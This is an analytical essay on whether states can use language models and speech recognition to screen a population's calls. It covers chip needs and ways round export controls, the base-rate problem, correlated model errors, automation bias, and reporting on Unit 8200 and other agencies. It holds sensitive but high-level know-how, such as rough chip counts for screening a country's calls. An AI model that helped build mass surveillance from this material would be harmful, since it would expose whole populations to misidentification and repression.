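Processing phone calls takes so few chips that an agency could realistically smuggle them in. A country of 10 million people who talk as much as Americans would need roughly 410 A100s for transcription and the filtering cascade, which would fit in about 50 ordinary servers. This estimate assumes a fast speech recogniser for the country's language. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people over a scheme that had allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through other countries. Gaming graphics cards also have enough memory to run the speech recogniser Parakeet, and shops sell them in most countries.

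China can also make its own chips. Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Huawei was getting round Western restrictions. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If a Huawei chip matches an A100, that is 14 times the number needed to screen American calls, though it is few for a country trying to compete in frontier AI. iFlytek's chairman said in 2023 that Huawei's best chip did match the A100, but he had a reason to praise it, because the Entity List had cut his company off from Nvidia's chips and it was working with Huawei to replace them.

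Russia has a much weaker chip industry, and the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. Even so, the servers behind Russia's Max messenger transcribe users' voice messages. The controls have evidently not deprived Russia of machine transcription, though this doesn't prove it could process all its phone calls.

A state can also rent chips abroad. US controls mainly restrict where companies send the hardware, though members of Congress have proposed a law to cover remote use. The supply outside the United States is growing. Amazon is working with the Saudi company HUMAIN on a site with up to 150,000 AI chips, more than ten times what the weak claim requires for American calls. There is no sign that the site is intended for surveillance. Renting poses a serious risk for an intelligence agency, because the host company or its government might inspect the data or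 cut off the service. At least one agency has accepted that risk, since Israel kept its archive of Palestinian calls on a commercial cloud.

The evidence favours the sceptics on calls and text messages. Controls might still delay a poor state that has no fast speech recogniser for its language, since it would need either thirty times as many chips or engineers who could train a faster one. They could also make it harder for China or Russia to use a frontier model to analyse everything. But a state that only wants to screen its citizens' calls needs a few hundred to several thousand chips of a type on sale since 2020, and many governments can buy those legally.

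## Errors, rare targets and what counts as good enough

A state may be able to buy enough chips to screen a whole country's calls, but the argument also depends on the fifth premise, that the output is accurate enough for its purpose. If the purpose is to find a few dangerous people, the main difficulty is that when almost nobody in a population is a target, even a very accurate system flags far more innocent people than targets.

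### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are planning attacks, and software that screens everyone's communications flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of the people flagged would be plotters.

Bayes' rule gives the answer for any set of inputs:

precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *a* × (1 − *b*))

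Precision is the share of flags that are right. Recall, *r*, is the share of plotters that the software flags (0.99). The base rate, *b*, is the share of the population who are plotters (0.00001). The false-alarm rate, *a*, is the share of everyone else that the software flags (0.001). With these values, precision is 0.0098, so about 1% of flags are right.

Even if the software caught every plotter, still only about 1% of its flags would be right, so the false-alarm rate has to fall. For half the flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag only 990 of the country's innocent people, or about one in 100,000, which is a hundredth of the assumed rate. For nine flags in ten to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 900,000.

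The problem gets worse if the software judges calls one at a time. Assuming an average call lasts three minutes, Americans make about 2,350 calls per person a year. If the software wrongly flagged a random 0.1% of innocent calls, it would flag about nine in ten innocent people at least once a year.

Computer scientists made this kind of argument in 2003 about Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme on searching personal records for signs of terrorism. The Association for Computing Machinery told Congress that a 99.9% accurate system run every month could wrongly identify 3 million citizens a year. In *Information Awareness*, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) objected that this treated each month's errors as independent, which could make the total up to ten times too high. The same correction applies to the figure of nine in ten, because the software may wrongly flag the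 same person many times. A demolition contractor who talks about explosives at work, for example, might set it off every week.

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jonas and Harper compared the search for terrorists to testing everyone for an uncommon disease. Their hypothetical test detects 99% of cases and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one in 1,000 of 300 million people has the disease, the test finds 297,000 cases, and almost 3 million healthy people are sent for a biopsy. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) warned that any realistic threshold for flagging individuals would probably produce "enormous numbers of false positives".

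Whether 100,000 false alarms are too many depends on what the agency does with them. If an analyst can check each flagged person in five minutes, five analysts can get through the list in a year. If each person needs a week's investigation, the agency needs about 2,200 investigators, who will spend 99% of their time on innocent people.

### Whether later stages remove the false alarms

Kim Taipale, who ran a policy research centre, accepted this arithmetic but not the conclusion. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) complained that critics imagined one program making a single pass through one database. Real detection systems work in stages, he said, and collect more data only on the people picked out by the previous stage.

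Suppose a second stage keeps 99% of the plotters it receives, which leaves 980. The number of innocent people who remain depends on how often it repeats the first stage's mistakes:

| Share of false alarms that the second stage repeats | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (errors unrelated to the first stage's) | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 49% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9% |
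| 50% | 50,000 | 2% |

A second stage whose errors are unrelated to the first's almost solves the problem, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

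The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably weak candidates, but having 20 employers gave applicants much less of a second chance than one would expect.

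Forecasting is closer to the task of judging who might be dangerous. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. For human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen, the kind of error that causes false alarms. The models were already old by 2026, and neither group of researchers tested intercepted calls, so their results can't show which row of the table applies. However, they make the top row implausible for a cascade of similar language models.

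The stages of the cascade can also share errors because they all use the same text. If the speech recogniser transcribes "van" as "man", both the small and large models receive the error. Both may also flag an innocent message about lending friends a van for a phone-free camping weekend, because it resembles a guilty one. A more capable model can still improve on a simpler filter by analysing the same material more carefully, as Lermen and colleagues found when they matched online profiles. But a different kind of evidence, such as travel records or phone movements, gives an agency a more independent check.

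Links between people are one such kind. The National Research Council suggested looking for suspicious groups, because people planning a large attack usually work together. An agency could drop a flagged person who has no contact with other flagged people, but it would then miss anyone acting alone. According to Taipale, links could also recover plotters an earlier stage had missed. Jensen and colleagues found in a simulation that combining links, scores and repeated passes greatly improved accuracy, but warned that their model was extremely simple and left out many complications of real data.

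### Ranking people instead of flagging them

Software can also rank everyone by score, and the agency can decide how far down the list to go. An agency with time for 1,000 investigations would start at the top, where the share of plotters should be highest.

This is a sensible way to use the software, but it doesn't avoid the base rate problem. The National Research Council observed that in practice agencies will draw a line somewhere and investigate the people above it. For half of the top 1,000 names to be plotters, no more than 500 of the country's innocent people, or one in 200,000, can score higher than the 500th plotter. A country may well have more than 500 crime novelists, war reporters and players of violent games, whose messages could resemble those of plotters.

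Taipale preferred to judge a list by its "lift", meaning how much more common targets are on it than in the whole population. A list from 2001 shows how much the choice of measure matters. After the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company, searched for people in America with characteristics he thought might suggest links to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 names, including five of the 19 hijackers.

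Jonas and Harper considered Asher's list a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong. But hijackers were about 66,000 times as common on the list as among 300 million Americans. Their better objection is that Asher made the list after the attacks, when he knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated, so nobody can say how well he would have done a month earlier.

### Starting from a known person or event

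Much intelligence work starts from a known person or event rather than a search for unknown people. Police may have a suspect and want to know his contacts, or they may want to hear the calls made near where a bomb exploded.

Jonas and Harper strongly favoured investigations that start from known suspects. Before the September 2001 attacks, US authorities suspected two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, and knew they had entered the country. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book under his own name. The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent as a routine lead, with 30 days to open a case.

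Bayes' rule shows why starting from a suspect works much better. Suppose that 10,000 people have been in contact with known plotters and that 100 of them are also plotters. The software from the first example, with the same error rates, would flag 99 plotters and about 10 innocent people, so 91% of its flags would be right. The National Research Council likewise judged that searches from a known person or event were certain to be very useful. It expected minimal benefit from looking for unusual behaviour with no such starting point and no past cases to learn from, because ordinary people often do unusual things.

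This is a good answer to the objection that the base rate makes intercepted calls useless, but it supports something narrower than the weak claim. To find a suspect's old calls, an agency needs to have stored everyone's calls and perhaps transcribed them, without needing software to judge them all in advance.

### Predictions that nobody can check

The error rates of 99% and 0.1% are assumptions, and an agency would struggle to replace them with measurements for predictions about people. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, explained why in Just Security in July 2026. If a model flags a man as a threat and he never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped him. If a man attacks without having been flagged, the model may have failed, or nobody could have foreseen the attack.

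Airport scanners don't have this problem, because staff can open a bag and look. An intelligence agency can roughly estimate the false-alarm rate by investigating a sample of the people its software flags, but measuring how many plotters the software misses is far harder. In the first example, ten plotters go unflagged among nearly 99.9 million other people, so investigators would have to examine about 10 million people at random to expect to find one.

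Agencies can test the software by planting invented plotters in the data or by checking whether it would have detected past attackers. The National Research Council considered success on past cases a minimum requirement, but pointed out that such tests can't cover a kind of attack that has never happened.

Language models have weakened a related objection. Jonas and Harper argued that companies can train software to detect fraud because they have thousands of examples a year, whereas terrorist attacks are too few and too varied to provide a pattern. A language model can work from a written description of what to look for, so an agency can build a detector without many examples, but it still has too few to test the detector properly.

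Descriptions are much easier to check than predictions. Someone who speaks the dialect can listen to a call between cousins in Tunis and determine whether they agreed to meet on Friday.

### Invented, misheard and unstable output

Descriptions can still contain errors that a reader has no reason to suspect. Whisper produced transcripts that were far too long for about one in 400 short Arabic clips. At that rate, a recogniser transcribing American calls would make the same error in 2 billion calls a year.

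Errors carried into a summary are most dangerous in names and numbers, because investigators act on them. Even the best speech recogniser that Baumgartner and colleagues tested in 2026 got such details wrong in almost a third of recordings. The National Research Council noted that misdialling a phone number might be enough to turn someone into a person of interest, and a number transcribed wrongly could do the same to a stranger.

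Answers can also change from one run to the next, because a language model usually chooses each token partly at random. Faiza Patel gives this as one reason to doubt the models, but doesn't say how often it happens. Engineers can reduce the randomness, as Spiro did in his tests, but small changes in the wording of a question may still alter the answer. If two runs disagreed about one person in 1,000 in a country of 100 million, the choice of run would decide whether each of 100,000 people came under suspicion.

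### Analysts who trust the software

An agency can have an analyst check everything before anyone acts on it, but this helps only if the analyst notices when the software is wrong. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that check software for security flaws, distinguishes two kinds of error, following bad advice and overlooking problems that the software didn't flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a way to measure the first kind. It focuses on cases in which someone starts with the right answer and abandons it after seeing a wrong one from a machine.

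The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Analysts may likewise leave errors in translated summaries, because checking a summary against a noisy recording takes a lot of effort.

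Professionals may do better than these volunteers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who have no stake in the task and earn more by working quickly. Three of the nine tested experts on their own kind of work and found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias had also tested such experts. But most of the studies that found bias involved predictions. The survey says predictions may encourage bias because they are difficult, and predicting who is dangerous is at least as hard as the predictions in those studies.

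Analysts also have reasons to agree with the software. Nobody is likely to blame an analyst for passing on a flag, but clearing someone who later kills people could end the analyst's career. The National Research Council thought young and inexperienced staff were especially likely to accept the computer's conclusion because it was the safer choice. Analysts who do this repeat the software's mistakes, so adding a person to the cascade may remove far fewer false alarms than the agency expects.

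One remedy that *Trusting the Tool* mentions is to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. In a cascade, though, a call reaches the analyst only if the software has selected it, so its arrival reveals the recommendation. To hide it, the agency would have to mix in calls the software had rejected and pay analysts to read those too.

### Tracing a claim to its source

US intelligence agencies are subject to written standards meant to catch unsupported claims. Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs) 203 and 206 require analysts to document the source of each claim in a finished report, describe how credible the sources are and separate what they know from what they infer. ICD 206 also requires enough detail for a reader to find and check the sources.

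Faiza Patel argues that a language model can hardly meet these standards, because it generates text from statistical patterns in its training material. If it writes that a militia is short of money, the sentence may not come from any particular document. A model also can't reliably describe a source's credibility if it can't identify the source.

Retrieval-augmented generation partly addresses this objection. The software searches an archive for relevant documents, gives them to the model, and instructs it to base its answer on them and cite them. A summary of intercepted calls could link each sentence to the recording and the exact second. Faiza Patel says the method's effectiveness in this setting is unproven, and the government hasn't disclosed whether it has adopted the method.

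A reader can check a citation, but having one doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim or that the search found everything relevant. Nor does it show whether a caller was boasting. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst can easily check a link to ten seconds of clear speech, but forty citations to calls in a dialect the analyst doesn't speak might only make a bad answer look well researched.

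Retrieval therefore works best for statements about what someone said. A judgement that a caller is dangerous is still an inference, however many calls the model cites. The standards apply to finished reports, so a flag that only leads an agency to watch someone may never have to meet them.

### What the state wants the output for

The acceptable error rate depends on what happens to the people the software flags. For example, the National Research Council said an agency would want more certainty before stopping someone from boarding a plane than before looking at more of that person's records. It said that people, not the technology, have to set the threshold.

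A state that wants fair prosecutions needs very high precision by the time it brings charges. Even at the 91% precision of an ideal second stage, about one defendant in eleven would be innocent. Flags can help such a state decide where to investigate, but its courts need the original recording and other evidence. Taipale, who defended the technology, wanted agencies to treat its results as a reason to investigate further and never as proof of guilt.

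A security service looking for four bombers among 60 million people has less room for error at the start. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 60,000 people. If three dozen officers each checked one person a week, they would need 37 years to check them all.

A government that wants to suppress dissent has a much easier task, because dissent is common. Suppose 5% of its 100 million people criticise it in private, and its software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both rates are worse than the plot detector's, yet the software flags 4.5 million critics and 950,000 other people, so 83% of its flags are correct.

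Such a government may not need that much accuracy. The National Research Council imagined a metal detector that couldn't detect metal and buzzed at random for 30% of visitors. As long as nobody knew how it worked, it might still deter people from carrying weapons. Similarly, people who believe the state reads their messages, and who see their neighbours arrested, will be careful what they say even if the software picked the wrong neighbours. Random mistakes may frighten them more, since they can't work out which remarks are safe. An official who only wants a pretext for an arrest, as press reports have alleged of Israel in the West Bank, can use a misleading transcript as easily as a correct one. Inaccurate software doesn't protect people from a state like this, and the 950,000 who never criticised the government may have no way to prove the software was wrong.

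## What agencies are known to have built

Agencies keep their methods secret, so what a state could do is easier to estimate than what any state has done. The public evidence varies in strength. An official statement is most convincing when it harms whoever makes it, as when a supplier admits that a customer misused its product. Agencies' announcements are less reliable because officials choose what to mention.

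Leaked documents are usually good evidence of what a system was meant to do, since staff wrote them for colleagues, though sales material may exaggerate. Anonymous sources don't risk their reputations by lying, as named sources do, so it matters how many there are and whether documents support them. Purchases are the weakest evidence. For example, a contract for cloud storage shows that an agency wanted storage, but not what it keeps there.

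Israel's surveillance of Palestinians is the best-documented case of AI applied to a whole population's private communications. Journalists have obtained leaked company files and interviewed many insiders, an officer has publicly described part of the work, and a supplier has confirmed some of the reporting.

### Unit 8200's language model

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence agency and roughly equivalent to the NSA, was building a language model similar to ChatGPT. The unit trained the model on phone conversations and text messages intercepted from Palestinians, according to the Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner ran as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed, according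 to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*.

The best evidence comes from Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader in a public lecture in Tel Aviv in 2024. He said the team had tried to gather all the Arabic material Israel had ever held as training data. He also said that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, his colleagues excitedly imagined AI agents replacing every intelligence officer, reading all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predicting who the next terrorist would be. This is close to the strong claim, but Sayedoff was describing a first reaction, and the team initially made little progress.

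OpenAI refused to let the unit run its model on an internal system cut off from other networks, and existing models could handle standard Arabic but not the dialects people speak. Speech recognition is also weaker on dialects. Whisper made three times as many errors in Lebanese Arabic as in standard Arabic.

The project advanced after October 2023, when the Gaza war brought reservists from technology companies into the unit. Ori Goshen, a co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on it during their reserve duty.

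Spoken Arabic is scarce online, so calls with no intelligence value were useful for training. A security source gave the example of someone phoning to say he was waiting outside a school. Another source put the training data at 100 billion words. That would be about 11 million hours of conversation if it had all come from phone calls, but the unit also used other Arabic material.

The security sources said the model was meant to answer questions about particular people. Goshen, speaking of such tools in general, said an officer could ask whether two people had ever met or whether someone had committed a particular act. Answering would require finding and combining information from many conversations, which is much harder than labelling one call. Goshen also warned that these models often give nonsensical answers. An intelligence source who had followed the army's work said that tools of this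 kind let him track human rights activists, monitor Palestinian building in the West Bank and look for planned shootings.

The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024. The journalists could not establish whether it had entered service, and there seems to have been no public confirmation since. The army declined to answer their specific questions, saying only that professionals supervised any use of technology through "a rigorous process" to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

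According to the anonymous sources, smaller models were already transcribing calls, translating them from spoken Arabic into Hebrew, sorting them and making them searchable. Two sources said the army used these models to identify Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Another said the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid.

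Translation may have had a larger effect than prediction. Commanders in the West Bank could read intercepts without knowing Arabic or waiting for Unit 8200's linguists, then choose people to arrest. One source said a commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month. If that account is right, the software removed the shortage of linguists that NSA staff had complained about, and arrests rose even though nobody had shown that the output was accurate.

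### The archive on Microsoft's cloud

In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' mobile calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Their reporting drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* traces the project to a wave of attacks in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer responsible for the West Bank, responded by trying to track everyone. He became the unit's commander in 2021 and met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later that year. The archive began operating in 2022.

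Before that, the unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it had classed as suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. With Azure, it could store the calls of millions. The unit typically kept calls for about a month, and longer when it wanted to. If officers became interested in someone, they could listen to that person's calls from before anyone suspected them, as NSA analysts could with SOMALGET.

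The archive's size is uncertain because the journalists could not tell how much of the Israeli military's data on Azure belonged to Unit 8200 and how much to other parts of the army. According to the leaked files, the military had 11,500 terabytes on Azure's Dutch servers in July 2025, and less in Ireland. The journalists equated the Dutch total with about 200 million hours of audio.

The figure in hours implies audio stored at 128 kilobits a second, about ten times the rate a mobile phone uses for compressed speech. The same space could hold far more calls in a more compact format.

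"A million calls an hour" was a slogan inside the unit and may describe a goal rather than a measured rate. If the unit recorded a million calls every hour and each lasted three minutes, a month's calls would total 36 million hours. That is less than a fifth of 200 million hours, so either the unit kept many calls for much longer than a month or a large part of the data was something else.

Sources said that Unit 8200 turned to Microsoft because its own servers lacked the space and computing power. One insider objected that buying servers would have been much cheaper. Disk prices support this claim for storage. At $20 a terabyte, bare disks for 11,500 terabytes would cost about $230,000. Servers and spare copies would multiply that several times, but Microsoft expected the whole partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

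### What the unit used it for

Three Unit 8200 sources said the archive had helped officers prepare airstrikes in Gaza. One said that before bombing someone in a crowded area, officers would examine calls made by people nearby. Some in the unit claimed that colleagues had used the archive in the West Bank to blackmail or detain people, or to justify killing them after the fact. An officer said the army found "the excuse" in the archive when it wanted to arrest someone without good reason.

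Other sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks, but the published accounts include no case that outsiders could check. The system did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but this is only weak evidence about how well the method works, because the archive initially focused on the West Bank and the attackers came from Gaza.

All these accounts describe people searching stored calls, not a language model reading every call as it arrives. The unit did screen text messages in this way, with a simpler program called "noisy message" that scanned all texts between Palestinians in the West Bank and gave each a risk score based on whether it contained suspicious words. It could pick out messages in which people discussed weapons or wanting to die.

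The program was still in use in 2025 and is the clearest known example of the weak claim's first stage. But it seems to have analysed words rather than meaning, so it would presumably have missed the message about the van.

Before the archive became public, Human Rights Watch (2024) had similarly concluded that the army's digital tools apparently relied on systematic surveillance of all Gaza's residents. It could not document when or where the army used the tools.

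### What Microsoft confirmed

Microsoft initially said it had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians' calls through its services. An earlier review had found no evidence that the army had used its products to harm people in Gaza. On 15 August 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

Six weeks later Microsoft's president told employees that the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's report. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) mentioned the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

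This is the strongest piece of evidence in the case, since Microsoft had good commercial reasons to find nothing. It also conflicts with the army's statement, issued after the August report, that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. But the reviewers looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, not the customer's files. They could confirm that the ministry used the storage and the AI services, but not what the recordings contained or what the AI did with them.

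Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left those findings unchanged. The company still sells the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at Microsoft had worried that some staff in Israel had not told headquarters everything they knew. The summary does not mention that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business and several other managers were leaving or had left.

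The recordings probably survived. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that the unit moved the data within days of the first story and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud (excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). Neither the army nor Amazon commented on the plan.

### Why this was an easy case

Israel controls the telecommunications infrastructure that Palestinians depend on, so it can obtain ordinary calls and texts without breaking encryption or asking another government. An agency trying to record a foreign country's calls would first have to get into that country's networks.

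The population is also small, with about 3 million Palestinians in the West Bank and roughly 2 million in Gaza. Even a million calls an hour is about a ninetieth of the American rate, if American calls also last three minutes on average. With a recogniser as fast as Parakeet, about 100 A100 chips could transcribe that many calls as they came in. Whisper would need about 1,500 chips, and either model would first need training on the local dialects.

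Most people in both territories speak closely related dialects of one language, and Unit 8200 had linguists and years of recordings to train its software. India's agencies would face far more speech in many more languages. The Israeli case therefore shows that a state can store most of a population's calls and screen its texts when conditions are favourable. It is weaker evidence that a large country could do the same, and no evidence that a state could do it to people whose networks it doesn't control.

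### The United States

The most detailed documents on how the NSA uses machines to listen to calls are the leaked newsletters from 2006 and 2011, which are older than today's language models. More recent evidence consists of short official remarks and press reports.

The New York Times story about the agencies' chip shortage contains the most direct description of AI applied to intercepts. The story, as reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, described AI as particularly valuable for finding intercepts that analysts had overlooked. It cited current and former officials but did not attribute this description to any of them. It also didn't say which models the agencies used, how many intercepts they had found or whose communications these were. If the description is right, the agencies were using AI on material they had already collected, which is far less than having it read everything that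 passes through a network.

In September 2026, the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI would do work that takes days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). This prediction was about analysts' work in general, so it isn't evidence that the agency already screens calls with a language model.

The NSA has used frontier models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, approved its continued use of Anthropic's model during the chip shortage, according to The Next Web. In June 2026, parts of the agency lost access to Claude Mythos 5 when the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The NSA may not have used these models to read intercepts, since it also defends government networks and has many other uses for them.

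In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The agency had a key role in a new voluntary government programme for testing models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The remark fits that role at least as well as it fits a demand for better tools to analyse calls.

One reason for the NSA's interest became public in December. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said jointly that their researchers had independently found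 mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

No number of chips can find a modern encryption key by trying every possibility, but a mathematical weakness could provide a shortcut. An agency able to exploit one might read some of the encrypted traffic it had copied from cables, including traffic it had stored earlier. There is no public evidence that any agency has done this.

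### The United Kingdom

Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, tried to find out how British agencies use AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concluded that intelligence agencies "appear to be" using AI to gather and make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. The group thought the software could probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets.

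Most of this is inference, as the group acknowledges, because it had to work from leaks, public statements and vague procurement documents. For example, it cites a 2021 Financial Times report that Amazon's cloud would host data for the British agencies, and an extra £330 million over four years for a national security investment fund, some of which may go to AI. Both are consistent with machine analysis of intercepted messages, but the government would have other reasons to buy cloud storage and invest in start-ups.

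Intelligence agencies have officially confirmed only general uses of AI. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, wrote that their agencies used AI for summarising and for helping to "identify key information in a sea of data". They didn't say whether this data included phone calls.

GCHQ's interest in using AI on intercepts is easier to establish. It commissioned *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (2020) from RUSI, a defence think tank, which consulted people across the British national security community. RUSI listed translation, speaker identification and filtering bulk-collected material among the uses it had identified. It also judged that systems for predicting an individual's behaviour would probably be of limited value for assessing threats. The report is good evidence of what experts thought AI could do for GCHQ, but it doesn't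 show which uses the agency had adopted.

Three years later, GCHQ, MI6 and the domestic security service, MI5, were lobbying for weaker limits on training AI with large sets of personal data (Davies and Defer, 2023, *UK spy agencies propose weakening safeguards that limit AI training*). The agencies called the existing limits "burdensome", so they were probably training such models or planning to. But personal datasets can include more than intercepted messages, such as travel records, so this too leaves open whether a British agency uses a language model to analyse people's calls.

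### China

Much of what is known about Chinese surveillance concerns cameras or public posts. OpenAI's 2025 threat reports on misuse of its models mostly fit this pattern. In February, the company described accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on code for a tool that monitored social media for protests in the West. The users said the tool sent reports to Chinese authorities. In October, OpenAI described someone who had asked for help with a proposal to track Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records. OpenAI's reports are first-hand evidence of what users asked for, but the company can't see what they later built with other models.

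The best evidence on private messages comes from experiments on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app with more than a billion users. In 2020 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab sent politically sensitive documents and images between accounts registered outside China. WeChat then blocked the same files from reaching an account registered in China. The company must therefore have examined files in the foreign users' private chats and added them to its blacklist.

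The WeChat experiment is strong evidence because other researchers can repeat it. It shows that software examines private messages on a very large service, but the software runs on the company's own servers and is used for censorship. The experiment could not reveal whether WeChat's owner, Tencent, passed what it learned to the police.

In 2019, Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found a database left open on the internet that he said covered about 364 million online profiles. It contained private chats from services such as WeChat and QQ, linked to people's identity numbers, and the system distributed the records to local police stations. This suggests that police could read many people's chats, but Gevers did not find a language model that interpreted them.

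For phone calls, the best account comes from Human Rights Watch, which reported in 2017 that iFlytek was helping China's Ministry of Public Security build a pilot system to recognise chosen people's voices in phone conversations. Police in Anhui province had collected 70,000 voice samples by 2015. The project's existence is well supported, since much of the evidence came from official documents and iFlytek's own material. Such a system has to process many people's calls to find one voice, but it doesn't need to understand what they say.

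The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, reported in December 2025 that the Chinese state was supporting language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion. Such models could also process private messages in those languages, but building them doesn't prove that anyone uses them for that.

### Russia

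The strongest recent evidence from Russia is InterSecLab's examination of the Max messenger, though it did not establish that the security services analyse the messages and transcripts on Max's servers.

In 2023 The New York Times described leaked files from a group of Russian companies that offered surveillance tools to the state. One of the tools, NetBeholder, could not read messages on WhatsApp, Signal or Telegram, but it analysed patterns in internet traffic to tell when someone was making a call or sending a file on those apps. It could also map a person's contacts and work out whether two phones had been in the same place.

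NetBeholder extracts metadata from encrypted traffic, which helps show who knows whom but contains no message text for a language model to analyse. Some of the documents were sales material, which is better evidence of what the product was supposed to do than of how widely Russian agencies used it.

### What no public source shows

As of early December 2026, no public source confirms that any state uses a language model to read all of a large country's domestic traffic. Israel's program for scoring texts covered a few million people and looked for suspicious words. WeChat's filters cover far more people, but the published experiments don't show that a language model interprets every conversation.

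The lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think no such system exists. Unit 8200's archive operated for about three years before journalists described it, even though a foreign company hosted it and many people knew of it. An agency running a downloadable model on its own chips would have fewer outsiders to keep quiet. If a state had started screening its population's calls with a language model in 2024, the public might well not know yet.

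## Whether reading by machine counts as mass surveillance

A government that screened its population's calls with a language model might deny that this was mass surveillance, arguing that software had processed the calls and officers had listened only to the few it flagged. Whether that is a good defence depends on what "mass surveillance" means.

### What the term covers

A state conducts mass surveillance when it watches many people it has not chosen as targets. *Mass Seizure and Mass Search* (Brazeal, 2020) defines digital mass surveillance in roughly this way for people in the United States. American agencies have hundreds of thousands of foreign targets, but watching them is still targeted surveillance because the agencies chose each one. The people who wrote to those targets are a harder case, because the agencies took their messages without having chosen to watch them.

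Brazeal's definition leaves out people abroad. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, argued in a personal blog post of March 2026, Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, that domestic surveillance is worse because governments have unique power over the people who live under them. If so, the test should be whether a state can arrest the people it watches, whatever their citizenship. Most Palestinians in the West Bank are not Israeli citizens, but the Israeli army, which intercepts their calls, can also detain them.

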